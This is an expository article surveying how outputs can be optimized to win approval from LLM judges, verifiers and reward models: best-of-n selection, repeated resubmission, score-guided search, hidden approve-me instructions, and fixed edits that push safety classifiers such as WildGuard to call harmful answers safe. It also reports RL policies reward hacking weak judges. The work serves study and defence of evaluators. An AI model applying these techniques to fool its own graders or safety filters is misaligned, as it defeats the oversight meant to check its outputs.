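# Whether Outputs Can Be Optimized to Win a Judging Model's Approval, and Whether Such Attacks Transfer to Other Judges

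## Judges, adversaries and access

A judging model, or judge, is a machine-learning model that scores, ranks or approves outputs produced by people or other models, such as exam answers, essays, program patches or research papers. Most judges are now large language models that follow written instructions. The term also covers verifiers, which developers train to check answers, and reward models, which turn an output into a single number for use in training.

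*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function, R = P_θ(X, C). A model with weights θ takes one or more outputs X and a context C (the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples) and returns a verdict R. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which compares the verdicts of 37 models with ground-truth labels, counts every pairing of a model with a prompt as a separate judge. That convention seems right, because changing only the prompt template moved a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points in RobustJudge, a 2025 attack benchmark that Al Masoud and colleagues describe.

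### Where judges work

Judging models became common because human assessment is slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count overlapping words, miss most of what makes a text good. Their most visible use is in benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the nine evaluations behind a widely read ranking of language models, and several of them depend on judges. In one, a judge checks free-form answers against the known answer. In another, which asks for changes to open-source code, software tests and a judge with a rubric are both used for grading, and failing any blocking check brings the score to zero. In a third, judges compare two submissions for the same business task and pick the one with the better analysis or presentation.

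Judges such as Llama Guard and ShieldLM also act as filters, deciding whether a chatbot's answer is unsafe. Other judges review code or supply the reward when developers train a model on tasks that no simple rule can grade. Scientific publishing relies on them less. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI-written review, but *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reviews carried no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. An author who fooled that system would therefore have gained little, and only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.

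### Scores, comparisons and reference answers

A pointwise judge gives a single output an absolute score or a yes-or-no verdict. A pairwise judge compares two outputs and picks the better one, and a listwise judge extends this to ranking a longer list. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that a judge may score output A 5 and output B 4 but fail to pick A when comparing them directly, and that pairwise verdicts can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that pairwise comparisons agree with human evaluators more than scores do.

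An attacker has more control over a pointwise verdict, which depends only on the submitted output, than over a pairwise one. A pairwise verdict also depends on a rival output, which the attacker usually has not seen, and on which of the two comes first. In early experiments by Raina and colleagues (2024), which Al Masoud and colleagues summarize, short phrases appended to a text fooled judges far more easily when they gave absolute scores than when they compared texts.

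Either kind of judge may work with or without a reference answer. A reference makes the task easier, because the judge only has to check whether the answers match, but it doesn't always remove most of the judge's vulnerabilities. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave seven judges the reference answers to 471 mathematics problems and submitted 14 kinds of answer containing no mathematics. One small verifier accepted a single punctuation mark as correct for 63% of the problems.

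### Ground truth and the two kinds of error

Ground truth is whether an output is in fact good, by a standard that the judge only approximates. A false approval is a bad output that the judge approves, and a false rejection is a good output that it turns down. Suppose a judge handles 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are good (the numbers are invented):

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
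| Good by ground truth | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Bad by ground truth | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

The false approval rate, which many papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of bad outputs that the judge approves, here 40 of 400, or 10%. The false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects, here 60 of 600, also 10%. The share of approved outputs that are bad is a separate figure, here 40 of 580, or about 7%, and it depends on who is submitting. If only 100 of the 1,000 outputs were good, the same judge would approve 90 good ones and 90 bad ones, so half its approvals would be false. An adversary submits only bad outputs, so all the approvals it gets are false.

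Real judges can do much worse than the invented one. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) had small language models solve grade-school mathematics problems and set each judge's threshold so that it approved 80% of the correct solutions. The judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters and no reference answers, then also approved between 16% and 56% of the wrong solutions. A stricter threshold would have lowered that share, but the judges would have rejected more correct solutions.

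A false approval rate is also an average over a particular set of bad outputs, and an adversary can submit outputs unlike any in that set. The verifier that accepted the punctuation mark had an accuracy of 0.979 in ordinary testing. The model it was fine-tuned from was less accurate, but accepted the same mark on only 13% of problems. A judge's size is no guide to its resistance either. A verifier with half a billion parameters accepted each of the 14 degenerate answers on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model released in 2026, accepted essentially one of them. Developers can therefore fix a known vulnerability, but high accuracy is poor evidence that they have done so.

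Even the ordinary figure may overstate a judge's accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories.

Ground truth can be hard to establish. In mathematics, a rule can compare final answers, and the rule Lyu and colleagues used agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 responses. Elsewhere the standard is usually human opinion, and people disagree. Al Masoud and colleagues review a study of patches to Google's internal code by Shi and colleagues (2025), in which human raters working independently reached an agreement of only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the patches on which the raters were unanimous, about a fifth of those the judge approved were invalid. It is hard to define a false approval when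 the raters disagree.

### The adversary

An adversary is any person or process that makes outputs more likely to win a judge's approval without making them good. An adversary is defined by its aim and its access.

Strictly, an attack succeeds when the judge approves an output it should reject, but many experiments measure something weaker. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) rewrite the style of sound answers while preserving their meaning, and count any higher score as a success. By that measure, their attack succeeds more than 65% of the time and adds one to two points on a nine-point scale. This is enough to distort a leaderboard, but it affects an approve-or-reject decision only when the extra points put an output over the threshold.

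Access comes in four levels:

- With the judge's weights, the adversary can calculate how each change to the text would move the verdict, and follow the calculation. JudgeDeceiver, an attack from 2024, worked this way and succeeded 89% to 99% of the time against four open models of that period.
- With the judge's scores, it can only make queries (a query is one submission that returns a score or a verdict), but each score shows whether the last change helped. Yang and colleagues allowed their attack 25 interactions.
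- With one-bit verdicts, it learns "approved" or "rejected" and nothing else. A near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt.
- With nothing, it submits blind. It then needs a surrogate, a model that it controls and attacks in place of the target judge, the one whose approval it is after.

The last level is rarer than it sounds, because an adversary without access to the judge may still know how it is set up. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts and names its judges, which for the pairwise comparisons of business tasks are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone who can buy access to those three models can rebuild the panel and query the copy as often as they can afford, even if the benchmark limits submissions. Publishing these details is still useful, because outsiders would struggle to check a secret judge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models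 in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. This is reassuring for models that had not been tuned to the old graders, but it is little evidence of how a model tuned to them would fare after such a change.

A model trained on a judge's scores can act as an adversary without intending anything. During this training, the model is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Reinforcement learning has the policy produce outputs, scores each one with a reward, and adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely. After hundreds of rounds, the policy produces mostly whatever earns reward.

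When a judge's approval is the reward, a policy earns as much for a wrong answer the judge approves as for a correct one. Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a 3-billion-parameter judge. Over 150 steps, the share of the policy's answers to fresh problems that the judge approved rose from 65% to 93%, while the share that were correct fell from 61% to 44%. When the same recipe rewarded matching the true answers instead, accuracy rose to 65%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, approval rose less, from 66% to 78%, and accuracy stayed at 61%. No one had instructed the policy to deceive the judge. These models are very small by 2026 standards, so the percentages should not be carried over to larger ones, but the mechanism requires only a judge that approves some wrong answers and a policy that sometimes produces those answers.

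### Optimized outputs and their neighbours

Judges go wrong in several ways that are easy to run together. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simple decomposition, in which a judge's score is the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

An honest error is a judge's mistake about an output that nobody chose for its effect on the judge. For example, a judge without a reference answer may approve a wrong solution because it cannot solve the problem itself, a weakness that *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) notes from earlier work. A known bias is a publicly documented, systematic tilt in a judge's scores. The standard example is that judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, whether or not the extra text adds anything.

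An optimized output is one that a person or training process reached by selecting for the judge's approval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a clear case. An automatic prompt optimizer was improving a system whose written rationales went to a judge that gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer wrapped every rationale in a stock preamble full of those keywords, which raised the scores without breaking any rule or adding any meaning. In terms of the decomposition, the optimization pressure (how far selection or training has moved the outputs from what the generator would ordinarily produce) had increased the bias term.

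A hidden instruction, such as a comment in a code submission that directs the reviewing model to approve it, is instead meant to replace the judge's task, regardless of the code's quality. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates such instruction attacks from content attacks, which shift the verdict without any command. The difference matters for defence because a filter can look for signs of a command, which content attacks lack. The categories overlap. JudgeDeceiver optimized its injected text, and Yang and colleagues built their attack from eight stylistic edits drawn from published biases.

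Whether an output is optimized depends on how it was produced, so the text alone is often not enough to identify the kind of failure. One answer in Wang's experiment works through a problem about three children's drawings, gets every step right, and then adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The judge approved it. Both the wrong sum and the approval look like ordinary mistakes, but the answer appeared at step 57 of training against that judge.

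### The argument in four premises

The worry about judges that adversaries can optimize against comes down to four claims:

1. The judge approves some bad outputs.
2. An adversary can reach one of them in an affordable number of tries.
3. It can do so on a surrogate, with few or no queries to the target judge.
4. A separately trained judge approves the same output.

If all four claims hold, neither hiding the judge nor adding a second one is enough to prevent these attacks. Hiding the judge or limiting queries to it helps only to the extent that the third claim is false, and adding a second judge helps only to the extent that the fourth is false.

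The first claim is close to settled for the judges described above, but the second does not follow from it. The simplest way to get a false approval is best-of-n, which means producing n outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest. This works only if the n outputs include a bad one that the judge approves. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, only 19 of the unmodified policy's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds of degenerate answer. The researchers had to add these patterns to the policy's earlier training before it exploited any. Multiplying how often the policy then produced a pattern by how often the judge accepted it identified the first loophole exploited in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six. A policy therefore cannot exploit a loophole it never samples, but a person who has read about that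 loophole still could.

The third and fourth claims are both about transfer, which happens when a bad output optimized against one judge is also approved by another. A surrogate is itself a judge, so if separately trained judges generally approved the same bad outputs, the third claim would almost follow. But the third claim could be true even if judges did not generally share these errors, because the adversary picks the surrogate and can use a near copy of the target. A defender adding a second judge can choose one as different as possible from the first, or a held-out judge, whose verdicts are never available to whoever is optimizing.

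The literature on this is young. Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed 863 works for their survey of security in LLM judging and kept 45, three from 2024 and 33 from 2025. Only eight of the 45 present attacks on a judge. In two of those, the attack alters the judge itself, by poisoning its training data or rewriting its rubric, so they bear on none of the four claims. The survey also included preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations. That is an odd filter for such a new field, and it must have excluded some relevant work.

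The evidence conflicts on whether attacks transfer between judges. The survey reports that text optimized on Llama-3-8B fooled GPT-4 79% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 88% of the time, but newer models have long since replaced all three. Yang and colleagues tested later judges, such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that each had its own stylistic weaknesses and that an attack tuned to one did not readily transfer to another.

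## Choosing the best of many outputs

The simplest attack on a judge is to produce many outputs and let the judge pick, which can be done in two ways. In resubmission, the adversary submits outputs one at a time until the judge approves one. In ranking, or best-of-n, the adversary keeps only the top-scoring output. The literature often does not distinguish them. For example, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses the name "verified best-of-N" for resubmission.

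Choosing the best of many outputs requires the judge to score them, whereas resubmitting until one passes requires only a yes-or-no verdict against a fixed threshold. The score needed to win rises as more outputs are compared. The winner from a large set therefore scores near the top of the judge's range, where the judge may be least reliable.

### Resubmitting until the judge approves

Take an adversary whose outputs are all bad and a judge whose false approval rate is f. Each output fails with probability 1 − f. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is

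1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 2%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 64% after 50 attempts and 95% after 150. Making the judge more accurate increases the number of attempts needed only in proportion to the drop in f. At f = 0.1%, the adversary needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success, which is little protection if outputs are almost free to produce and nobody counts submissions.

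The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, because the same 2% average can come from very different rates across tasks. Suppose the judge always approves bad outputs on 2% of tasks and never approves them on the rest. Then the first attempt succeeds on 2% of tasks and further attempts add nothing. If f is instead 4% on half of the tasks and zero on the other half, fifty attempts succeed 44% of the time rather than 64%, and no number of attempts gets past 50%. For a given average f, uneven rates can only lower the success of repeated attempts, so the formula gives the adversary's best case on a task chosen at random. An adversary who can choose the task will pick one where f is high.

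The attempts also have to differ from one another. Resubmitting the same output helps only if the judge's verdict varies from call to call, and even then the verdicts are not independent, because some bad outputs are more persuasive than others.

### What an honest user gets

Most people who resubmit are not attacking anything. A programmer who asks a model for one patch after another until the tests pass is following the same procedure, but some of the outputs are good. Let a be the share of good outputs and t the judge's approval rate for them. Out of everything the generator produces, a share at is good and approved, and a share (1 − a)f is bad and approved. The share of approved outputs that are bad is therefore

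(1 − a)f / ((1 − a)f + at)

A judge might approve 5% of bad outputs (f) and 90% of good ones (t). If 80% of the generator's outputs are good, 1.4% of the approved ones are bad. If only 10% of its outputs are good, 33% of the approved ones are bad.

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so on any one task, an output approved at the fortieth attempt is as likely to be bad as one approved at the first. More attempts only make it likelier that some output is approved. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that, compared with using a judge that never approves a wrong output, making N attempts lowers the success rate by at most N times the judge's average false approval rate. With f = 0.1%, ten attempts lower it by at most one percentage point. A user who makes few attempts can therefore treat such a judge as nearly perfect, but the ceiling limits what many attempts can achieve.

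Asking the judge several times about each output and taking the majority verdict can make the results worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that voting lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies the false-approval rate, f, by more than the true-approval rate, t. For example, a judge might approve each good output on 90% of calls, approve a tenth of the bad outputs on 60% of calls, and never approve the other bad ones. A single call then gives f = 6% and t = 90%. A majority vote over many calls raises t to nearly 100%, but it also raises f to nearly 10%, because the bad outputs that passed on 60% of calls now pass almost every time.

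Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The judge was the few unit tests that come with each task, which run a program on sample inputs and check the results. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ extend the two sets with many hidden tests, and the researchers treated a program that passed all of them as correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, then checked how many of the programs that passed the ordinary tests failed the extended ones.

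That share was larger for weaker models, rising almost linearly as accuracy on a single attempt fell. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's approved output, the weak model cannot catch up, however many attempts it gets. Several models in the study were in that position relative to GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

The formula predicts this pattern, because a weak generator has a low *a* even if *f* is the same for every generator. Stroebl and colleagues also suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to fit the tests. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. The accuracy of approved programs doesn't show which explanation is right, since a low *a* and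 a high *f* both reduce it. Unit tests are not a judging model, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any judge with a false approval rate above zero.

### When to stop trying

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if computation is free and mistakes carry a penalty. A correct approved program earned one point, a wrong approved program lost between zero and eight points, and a task with no approved program earned nothing. They replayed the 200 programs for each task in 1,000 random orders and averaged the results. When the penalty for a mistake was four times the reward for a success, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

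Extra attempts do harm even if the bad share on any single task never changes, because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so those still open after several rejections are mostly hard ones, for which *a* is low.

The researchers built a small model of this with values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator gets them right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard and it gets them right 13% of the time. The judge approves every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through the first three attempts gives:

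| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still open | Correct and approved (share of all tasks) | Wrong and approved (share of all tasks) | Wrong share of this attempt's approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, because the third adds more wrong programs than correct ones.

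The best limit on the number of attempts was often below ten in the experiments. For the Code Llama and Command models, however, the share of wrong answers rose much more slowly with more attempts, and the best limit was much higher when mistakes carried a small penalty. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

Later work on mathematics also found that false approvals were more common when a model needed more attempts. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted an answer, and had human experts recheck a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models given the same rechecking task caught far fewer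 errors, marking only 24% and 13% of answers wrong in the hardest group. Anyone using either model to audit the verifier would have badly underestimated how often it accepted wrong answers.

The risk of a wrong approval makes the third attempt not worth making for an honest user, but an adversary wants wrong approvals and so has no reason to stop. This is one argument for capping the number of attempts.

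### Measuring how far ranking moves the outputs

Ranking needs a different kind of arithmetic, because there is no fixed threshold to clear. The usual approach is to measure the optimization pressure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here Q is the generator's ordinary distribution over outputs x, and P is the distribution after selection. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more likely selection makes x, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected outputs. It is zero when selection changes nothing, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For instance, keeping only the top tenth of outputs makes each of those ten times more likely, so the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

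Best-of-n has a neat formula. Replace each output by its percentile u in the judge's scores, as a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary outputs are spread evenly over that range. The best of n is below u only if all n are, which has probability u^n, so the winner's density is nu^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over winners gives

log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

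This expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). Researchers had long treated it as exact, but its derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. The paper's counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which the judge prefers. As n grows, the preferred output's probability rises from one half towards one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

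The bound is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that n draws hardly ever repeat one, which is typical of long texts but not of yes-or-no answers. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of n outputs outscores a single new output at most n/(n + 1) of the time. By the judge's own scores, most of the possible improvement in win rate therefore comes from the first ten or twenty outputs.

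### Where true quality peaks

The divergence measures how strongly the adversary has optimized the outputs, but not whether they have improved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on this question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings of so many outputs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then selected outputs by the smaller models' scores and tracked how the large model scored those outputs.

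True quality first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over ordinary outputs followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each judge. The α term is the improvement per unit of distance at the start, and the β term is the damage that accumulates as selection goes on. Setting the slope α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Beyond d = α/β, the selected outputs are worse than unselected ones.

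With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, and quality measured in standard deviations, the gain peaks at 0.80 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 147. Ten outputs already give a gain of 0.67. The gain falls to 0.76 at n = 1,000 and 0.53 at n = 60,000. The judge's own score never goes down, because the best of a larger pool cannot score lower than the best of a smaller one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as this pattern, in which, past some threshold, true reward falls below its level at the threshold while the judge's score and the divergence keep rising.

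The fit deserves some trust because Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so quality fell only after more selection. Replacing a 1.2-billion-parameter generator with one five times the size left the peak in quality at almost the same divergence.

The curve is an average, however, and results for single prompts are erratic. For one riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of ten answers was "A sponge", which the ground-truth model scored well. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the winner was an answer about tornadoes, which the small judge scored much higher and the ground-truth model much lower. At n = 30,000, the winner was about potholes, and its ground-truth score was higher than that of "A sponge".

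Independent, normally distributed noise in a judge's scores would not explain why quality falls. Suppose that each score is true quality plus such noise, and that quality is also normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects for quality and noise in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of every extra point of score reflects real quality. The winner is worse than its score suggests, but it still improves as n grows. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline to hard selection favouring outputs unlike the judge's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

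These models were small by today's standards, and the ground truth was itself a reward model with the same architecture as the judges. If it shared mistakes with the judges, as the researchers acknowledge it might, the experiment would have missed some of the damage.

### How much selection a judge's training data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data too, but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If a judge learns from M comparisons between pairs of outputs, and selection may move the outputs by at most K nats, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

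√min(log M, K)

The central assumption is that the true quality of each possible output is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The proof then derives two bounds on the gain, the first in terms of K. Shifting a normal distribution up by s standard deviations gives a KL divergence of s²/2 nats from the original, and no other way of raising the mean by that amount gives a smaller divergence. A divergence of K nats therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), which explains the square root in the earlier law.

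The bound from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs. The comparisons give the judge no information about any other output, so choosing one of those is no better than choosing at random. At best, the judge picks the highest of 2M normal draws, whose expected value grows only as σ√(2 log(2M)). The full version of the bound counts only the comparisons relevant to the prompt. To show that a judge can come close to both limits, Aouad and colleagues use all the comparisons on a set of about √(2M) outputs, which is small enough to compare every pair and rank the whole set.

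The researchers trained three smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reward model that served as the ground truth. They trained each judge on a number of comparisons, M, between 600 and 300,000, then recorded the highest true gain that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M.

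Because each point is already the best over n, the fits test only how the gain depends on M, and the formula's dependence on K rests on theory. A plain log M curve fitted almost as well, at 99.0%. When the researchers added noise to the training preferences, flipping about a third of the labels, the fits dropped to around 95% or 96%, and the log M curve fitted slightly better for the smallest judge.

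The finding that more data helps only slowly does seem solid. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. Under the theory, data has a larger effect on the number of outputs worth selecting from. Because K is roughly log n, the n at which further selection stops helping grows at a rate somewhere between √M and M.

The theory doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. The judge constructed in the proof gives each output the best possible estimate of its quality given the data, so a larger budget can never lower the expected quality. That judge lacks information about most outputs, but it doesn't have the loopholes that real judges have, like the verifier that accepted a lone punctuation mark.

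### Is log n too little pressure to matter?

These formulas suggest the objection that best-of-n is too weak to break a decent judge. Pressure grows only with the logarithm of n, so a thousand outputs amount to 5.9 nats and a million to 12.8. An adversary who generates a thousand times as many outputs only roughly doubles the pressure.

Whether that is right depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. Two hypothetical judges illustrate this. The first has errors that follow a normal distribution with the same spread as true quality. The second has one loophole, a feature found in one output in 1,000 that makes even a poor output outscore every output without it.

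| n | KL divergence (nats) | Judge with normal errors: quality of the winner, in standard deviations above average | Judge with a loophole: chance that the winner exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.4 | almost 100% |

With normal errors, ranking more outputs gives better winners. With the loophole, the last column follows the resubmission formula, with the loophole's frequency in place of f. The logarithm gives no protection against the loophole, because finding something that occurs once in n outputs takes about log n nats.

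Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formalized the general version of this point in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, which makes extreme values more likely than in a light-tailed distribution, where that probability shrinks at least as fast as some exponential. The researchers treat a score as the sum of true quality and an independent error, and keep only outputs that score above a rising threshold.

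Whether selecting outputs by score improves their quality depends on the distribution of the judge's errors. If the errors have a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to that of ordinary outputs as selection becomes stricter. This happens because a very high score almost always comes from one enormous error, which carries no information about quality. If the tail of the errors falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs grows without bound. Penalizing KL divergence, a common precaution when training a policy on a judge's scores, also fails when the errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies then reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no divergence.

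To see which case real judges resemble, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. For the larger model, the scores of random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) were ambiguous. These results are mildly reassuring, but 16,000 samples are unlikely to reveal a loophole that turns up once in a million outputs.

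Light-tailed errors also don't guarantee that harder selection improves quality. Gao and colleagues had found that quality fell, whereas independent errors with light tails should have made it rise. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors were not independent of quality. For example, suppose a judge scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly but is noisy about mediocre ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so hard selection returns mediocre outputs. Kwa and colleagues also allow that a better search might have found heavy tails in the open models, or that the models used by Gao and colleagues had them.

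A user can respond by choosing how hard to select. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how heavy the tail is for each prompt and selects aggressively only where it looks light. An adversary has no reason to be this cautious, because a judge with a heavy tail of errors is easier to fool.

Best-of-n will practically never find some of the high-scoring strings that a direct search can. Kwa and colleagues also ran such a search, using the 7-billion-parameter reward model's weights to decide which tokens to change. After eight hours on a single graphics processor, their best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary outputs. This is a modest success, but the chat model would have produced that string with a probability of about 1 in 10^582.

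## Improving outputs with the judge's feedback

Best-of-n samples each output independently, so later attempts don't benefit from earlier ones. An adversary who can see the judge's scores can do better by basing each new attempt on the highest-scoring version so far.

### Searching with scores and with verdicts

The adversary searches by repeatedly changing an output, submitting the new version to the judge, and keeping the change only if the score goes up.

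An adversary who sees the judge's scores can need far fewer submissions than one who picks versions at random. Suppose a bad essay has ten places where the writer can choose between two wordings. The judge gives one point for the better wording at each place and approves only the version with all ten points. One of the 1,024 possible versions passes, so picking at random takes about 1,024 submissions on average. An adversary who sees the scores needs at most 11, one for the starting version and one to test a change at each place. With twenty places, picking at random takes about a million submissions on average, and using the scores takes at most 21.

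Feedback from real judges is less useful than this. The effect of one change depends on the others, a score out of ten is too coarse to register small improvements, and many judges score the same text differently on different calls. The loop can also get stuck on a version that every small change makes worse. Some attacks therefore have a language model write each new version after reading the earlier ones and their scores, so it can rework a whole passage at once.

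With one-bit verdicts, the adversary in the example is back to guessing, because the judge rejects an output with nine good wordings just as it rejects one with none. But an adversary who already has an approved output, such as a sound essay, can introduce one flaw at a time and keep each flaw if the judge still approves. This leads to an essay about as bad as the judge will accept. If verdicts vary from call to call, the adversary can also submit one version many times and use the approval rate as a score. This takes many submissions, since even 50 only measure the rate to within about 14 percentage points.

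Averaging works much better across tasks. If the judge approves one habit on 60% of tasks and another on 10%, the difference soon becomes clear, even if the judge returns only one bit per submission. This is why training a policy can succeed using only the judge's verdicts.

### Edits that move real judges

The loop works only if some changes move the judge's verdict without fixing the output. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested such changes on four open models that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. In one set of tests, another model rewrote the answers in a new style, and fresh human labels agreed with the original ones at least 99% of the time. In another, the researchers added fixed text to each answer and left the harmful content in place. The table gives each judge's rate of false approvals, which is the share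 of harmful answers it called safe.

| Judge | Unchanged | Rewritten as a story | Harmless text added after | Harmless text added before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

No single edit works best on every judge. Adding harmless text after the answer made ShieldGemma stricter but made WildGuard fail completely, though WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four judges on unchanged answers. The experiment involved no feedback, since every edit was fixed in advance. But an adversary who could see a few verdicts would quickly learn which edit works best on a given judge and could then tune it. When the researchers made the added text much longer, the HarmBench classifier's false approval rate reached 94%. Each figure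 is based on only 50 answers, so a difference of a few points means little.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used RobustJudge, the benchmark mentioned in the opening section, to test a broader set of 15 attacks. Eight apply a fixed change, and seven search for an effective one. The attacks started from answers that people had confirmed to be poor. When the judge gave scores, an attack succeeded if the score rose by more than any real change in quality could explain. When the judge compared two answers, an attack succeeded if the judge failed to prefer a good reference answer.

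On machine translation, the strongest attack combined several fixed manipulations and used no feedback. It raised the scores of 94.6% of the poor translations. When comparing translations with the reference, the judge failed to prefer the reference 51.1% of the time. The attack ranked first on every measure for all four judges. Among the attacks that searched for a better output, those that rewrote the whole response using the judge's feedback did best. Those that relied on model weights or searched through the vocabulary transferred poorly, and on average they lowered scores after Li and colleagues adjusted for quality.

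This does not show that feedback is useless, because every search had a fixed and limited budget. The fixed manipulations also came from other people's trial and error, so an attacker who copies them benefits from feedback that others have already used.

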